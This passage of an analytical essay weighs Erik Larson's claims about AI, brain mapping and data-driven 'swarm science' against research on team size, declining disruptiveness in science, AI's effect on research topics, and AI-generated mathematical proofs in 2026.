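Other researchers have been producing the maps that Seung found missing. Jeff Lichtman's team at Harvard worked with Google Research to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. In FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, Lichtman discusses reconstructing an entire mouse brain next, which would be about a thousand times larger.

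AI has the well-defined job in this kind of work of helping to turn an enormous quantity of images into a map of cells. This use is consistent with Larson's position, since the "'Swarm' Science" essay accepts machine learning where the problem is well defined. Large maps might also help to settle the argument about Markram's 1%. Researchers could predict the wiring of a block of tissue from a small sample and then compare the prediction with the wiring they find.

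The worm gives reason for caution about whether such maps will explain how a brain works. Researchers finished mapping the connections of *C. elegans* in 1986, almost thirty years before Koch made his remark about the lack of a complete model. The map showed which neurons connect to which, but biologists still had to discover what the signals between them do. A mouse brain has vastly more neurons, so a map of it would be a remarkable resource for theorists, but there is little reason to expect the map itself to provide a theory.

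### Theories of the neocortex

In chapter 17 (from page 263), Larson turns to theories of intelligence that centre on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Kurzweil, in *How to Create a Mind*, describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and co-founded Numenta in 2005, first offered a theory based on memory and prediction, and later a new one in *A Thousand Brains* (2021).

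These theories are at least attempts at what Marder wanted, a general principle that leaves out most of the biology. But, as Mind Matters noted about Hawkins's 2021 book, it isn't clear what the neocortex does that the equivalent systems in birds and octopuses can't. If a crow can solve a puzzle without a neocortex, the particular anatomy of the neocortex can't be essential to solving puzzles. A defender could answer that different anatomy may carry out the same principle. That is plausible, but the neocortex would then be one example of intelligence among several, and the theorist would have to show that the principle holds for the others.

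Larson's argument from abduction is a further objection to these theories. A pattern recogniser picks out what resembles earlier cases, and a system that predicts from memory expects the future to resemble the past. Both look like induction. The turkey also predicted from memory, and its prediction failed on Christmas Eve. A theory of this kind still has to explain how a person who sees a wet road on a dry morning guesses that a hydrant has broken.

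That is a fair demand, but it doesn't refute the theories. People use their brains to think of the hydrant, so if the neocortex turned out to be a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, then pattern recognisers, suitably arranged, would be capable of abduction, and the gulf Larson sees between induction and abduction would close. He can't rule this out by pointing out that people perform abduction, because Kurzweil and Hawkins are trying to explain how the brain does it.

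## Whether data-driven research crowds out theory and individual ideas

Larson treats the Human Brain Project as one case of a wider problem. In "The End of Science?", chapter 18 of his book (pages 269 to 281), he argues that money and prestige now go to "swarm science", his disparaging name for research in which large collaborations pool data and play down the individual mind. He thinks such research produces many results but few ideas.

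### Wiener and megabuck science

Larson takes the argument from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the early 1950s Wiener drafted a manuscript called "Invention: The Care and Feeding of Ideas", published in 1993, long after his death. He had seen the Manhattan Project build the atomic bomb, and then the US Department of Defense and large companies take control of much of American research. He called the result "megabuck" science, and thought its leaders suffered from "a distrust of the individual" (page 270).

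Larson argues that an early bet on a new idea looks bad to a funder who has to justify it, because nobody can predict a new idea or tell what it is worth until long after someone has paid for the work (pages 271 and 272). A large project that applies existing theory looks safer because its backers can describe in advance what the money will buy. The AI myth then makes it easier to neglect people who have ideas, since there seems little point in cultivating human minds if machines will soon surpass them. Wiener thought that a society that doesn't value intellect will end up with fewer intellectuals and fewer ideas. Larson adds that one of the missing ideas may be the theory of general intelligence that AI needs.

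Wiener granted that a machine, or an organisation that uses people as cogs, can do a narrowly and clearly defined task. But he said that hoping to get important new ideas by shuffling old ones, with no first-rate mind to choose among them, is like hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce literature (pages 272 and 273).

Larson gave a more everyday example in *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation*, a Mind Matters News interview about the book. Film studios had bought software to predict blockbusters. Because the software learns from past hits, it favours films that resemble them and gives surprise hits low scores. He said a system trained on the data of Copernicus's day would likewise only have refined the Earth-centred model, which astronomers had been patching for centuries.

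The argument is plausible, but a funder who can't pick the one good idea can still fund many people and expect a few to succeed. Rich institutions have also supported individual thinkers. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 while working at Bell Labs, one of Larson's examples of megabuck science. In *After AI*, Larson credits the attention mechanism to eight researchers at Google, also a rich company. Large budgets therefore don't always crowd out individual ideas, and Larson needs evidence that they usually do.

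### Thiel's question

Larson took his closing question from a YouTube interview in which the technology investor Peter Thiel asked why innovation seemed to be drying up. Either a "derangement of the culture" suppresses good ideas, or people have already had most of them. The science writer John Horgan raised the second, bleaker possibility in his 1990s book *The End of Science*. If scientists have already made the great discoveries, they can only fill in the details with ever more expensive machines, and no reform of funding will help.

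Larson sees evidence for both explanations but favours the cultural one (page 278). He says he is optimistic largely because science gives us no reason to believe in an inevitable march to AGI. That is a poor reason, since machines could fail to reach AGI precisely because people had run out of ideas. He was franker in the interview, where he said, "I hope that we're not out of ideas". He could have given a better reason, because his book describes important things that nobody understands, such as how people arrive at explanations. Horgan would answer that some of these problems, such as consciousness, may be too hard for us.

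A third possibility is that new ideas now take more work. A physicist today has to learn far more than Newton did before reaching the edge of the subject, and may need colleagues who know the rest. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, mention that large teams help scientists cope with this burden of knowledge. If this burden is the main cause, swarm science may be a sensible response to the difficulty of having new ideas.

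The Thiel Foundation gave Larson a grant for his second book after he had reached his view, so the grant can't explain that view. But Thiel, a prominent believer in stagnation, has paid for some of Larson's later work.

### Do small teams have the new ideas?

The best-known evidence on Larson's side comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which Nature published in revised form in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and asked whether each one disrupted its field or developed existing work. Their measure relies on what later authors cite. If people cite a paper without citing its sources, it has probably replaced them. If they cite it together with its sources, it has probably built on them. For papers, the index is

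D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. The index runs from −1 (purely developing) to 1 (purely disruptive).

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a heavily cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Some of the effect reflects the different kinds of work that small and large teams take on, but nearly two thirds of it remained when the researchers compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

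One of their results fits Larson's argument especially well. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe proposals, or applicants may have written safe proposals to please them. Either explanation would fit the behaviour Wiener complained about.

But the index depends on how many sources a paper lists. Suppose that ten later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, four cite both, and six cite only the sources. Its score is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. If the same paper had a longer reference list, more of the later papers would happen to cite something on it, and the counts might become eight, six and twenty-six. The score would fall to (8 − 6)/40, or 0.05, though the paper's idea would be the same.

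Larger teams list more sources. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the teams' papers until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They then devised an index that compares a paper with each of its sources separately and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The index also separates Nobel-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones much better than the old disruption index.

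This badly weakens the case for small teams, but I wouldn't go as far as their title does.

A famous paper will tend to score well on the new index, because more papers cite it than cite any one of its sources. Large teams' papers attract more citations, so the index may partly be measuring fame. Huang and Xie also warn that their result doesn't show that adding people to a team makes its work more original.

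### Is science becoming less disruptive?

If Larson is right, new ideas should be getting rarer. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), a preprint by Park, Leahey and Funk that Nature published in 2023, reported such a decline. They scored papers and patents on nearly the same index, five years after publication, and found that the average score had fallen across fields.

Critics blamed the measured decline in disruptiveness on faulty records. If a database wrongly lists a paper as having no sources, no later paper can be counted as citing those sources, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) describes a check of 100 randomly chosen papers and patents with no recorded sources and a perfect score. In the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite sources.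 If such errors are more common in older records, they create a false decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the critics' own analysis still shows a statistically significant decline after correcting for the alleged biases.

Another kind of evidence also suggests a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the research, includes a study of 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016, in which the turnover of core concepts fell by about 16%. Some decline therefore looks likely, though its size is uncertain. Even if the average paper is less disruptive, the total number of new ideas could still have risen, because scientists publish far more papers than they used to.

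The timing of the decline is a problem for Larson's argument. Park, Leahey and Funk found that disruptiveness fell most steeply in the earlier part of their period, and the decline for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Larson dates AI's turn to large data sets to about 2000, which is too late for data-driven AI to have contributed to the decline. Megabuck science began early enough to have contributed.

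### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, tested the effect of AI more directly. They used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

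To compare the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on popular topics without building on each other's results.

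The study by Hao and colleagues supports Larson's view that researchers follow the data, since AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful. But they found almost no relation between AI use and funders' priorities, so the study doesn't support his claim that funders drive the process. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by much. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference it reports.

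AI research also doesn't look much like a swarm. Its teams had on average 1.33 fewer members, and the number of junior scientists fell from 2.89 to 1.99 per team. Wiener might have found this drop more worrying than large teams, because junior scientists would have the next generation's ideas.

Later studies have found mixed effects. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the diversity of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics after 2022 but fell in the health and life sciences. It also fell in computer science, where researchers were converging on deep learning and generative AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have widened research. Although it was trained on data about well-studied proteins, biologists used its predictions to explore neglected ones. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial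 Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Larson calls deep learning "a dead end" (page 275) and says AI of this kind lacks the general intelligence needed for "any real intellectual advance" (page 274). Later results in mathematics are a hard test of that claim. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

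The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, in which you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. No known efficient method always finds the best division, so computer scientists use methods that guarantee a good one. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the best possible result. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method would also solve a huge class of problems that most experts think have no efficient solution.

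Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, knew the usual codes and expected a natural one to work. She said the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with "some crazy recursive construction", and called it "alien craziness", in text messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). These were first reactions, sent on the night of the release, but few people were better placed to recognise a familiar technique.

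Another result contradicted what most experts expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it had access to the right source of classical information. The AI proved that it could. This is hard to reconcile with Larson's point about Copernicus, because a system that only extended prevailing opinion should have reached the answer the experts expected.

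Larson could reply that people chose the problems. In the interview he recalled that the young Alan Turing had distinguished the ingenuity a mathematician uses to work out a proof from the insight needed to see what is worth thinking about. Khot supplied the insight that his conjecture mattered. But one of Larson's own examples of insight was a mathematician coming up with a new proof, and inventing an unfamiliar code is hard to describe as mere working out. His claim that this kind of AI could make no real intellectual advance was wrong. The same results count against Horgan's pessimism, at least in mathematics, where many discoveries evidently remained to be made.

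Mathematics is a favourable case for machines because software can check a proof, whereas no software can check a theory of the brain in the same way. Wiener thought only a first-rate mind could pick the good ideas out of a heap of rearranged old ones, but a proof checker can reject every argument that fails.

AI did worse when researchers asked it to propose the research questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five agent systems. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from. They also matched later human research less well. These results are much closer to what Larson predicted, although the study dates from May 2026 and stronger models have appeared since.

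### Proofs that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that language models can solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

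The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reported in detail why 25 Fields medallists issued a joint warning. They argue that a famous problem is a landmark. People who solve one usually find new methods on the way, and their colleagues then simplify the work until students can learn it. They warn that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy the soil in which ideas grow. They add that teachers set problems to develop students' abilities, and that even a correct and novel idea from a machine needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it with the rest of the subject.

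This is very close to Wiener's "care and feeding of ideas", and it gives Larson a stronger argument than his own. The medallists' warning holds even if machines have excellent ideas, because people may lose the habits and training they need to understand those ideas.

The first reactions to the new proofs partly support the warning. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The computer-checkable version runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique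 Games’ Proof* (2026) also describes how competition with AI led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own amid rumours of the AI proof.

Some mathematicians do not share the medallists' alarm. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that understanding has always changed with its tools. The human proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively in the same way. Moshkovitz also imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

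Much depends on whether anyone will pay for interpreting the proofs. A company that wants to demonstrate its model needs only a correct proof, and explaining that proof brings little publicity. Larson's argument about funders applies better to interpreting the proofs than to discovering them.

### Has cognitive science learned nothing?

Larson complains in *After AI* that cognitive science has gained nothing from language models, which is also an objection to success without understanding. He adds that human intelligence is "not like a frontier model".

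Many researchers who use language models to study the mind would disagree. Some neuroscientists record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, then test how well the activity inside a language model predicts the recordings. Linguists have long argued over whether children could learn grammar from what they hear without being born with some of its rules. A language model learns grammar from text with no such rules built in, which shows that at least one kind of learner doesn't need them.

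Larson has fair answers to both. Like a brain simulation, a model can match the brain's activity without explaining how the brain produces thought. And a language model is trained on vastly more language than any child hears, so it may learn differently. But if it does, cognitive scientists can try to explain the difference, and they can now study it by training models on only as much language as a child hears.
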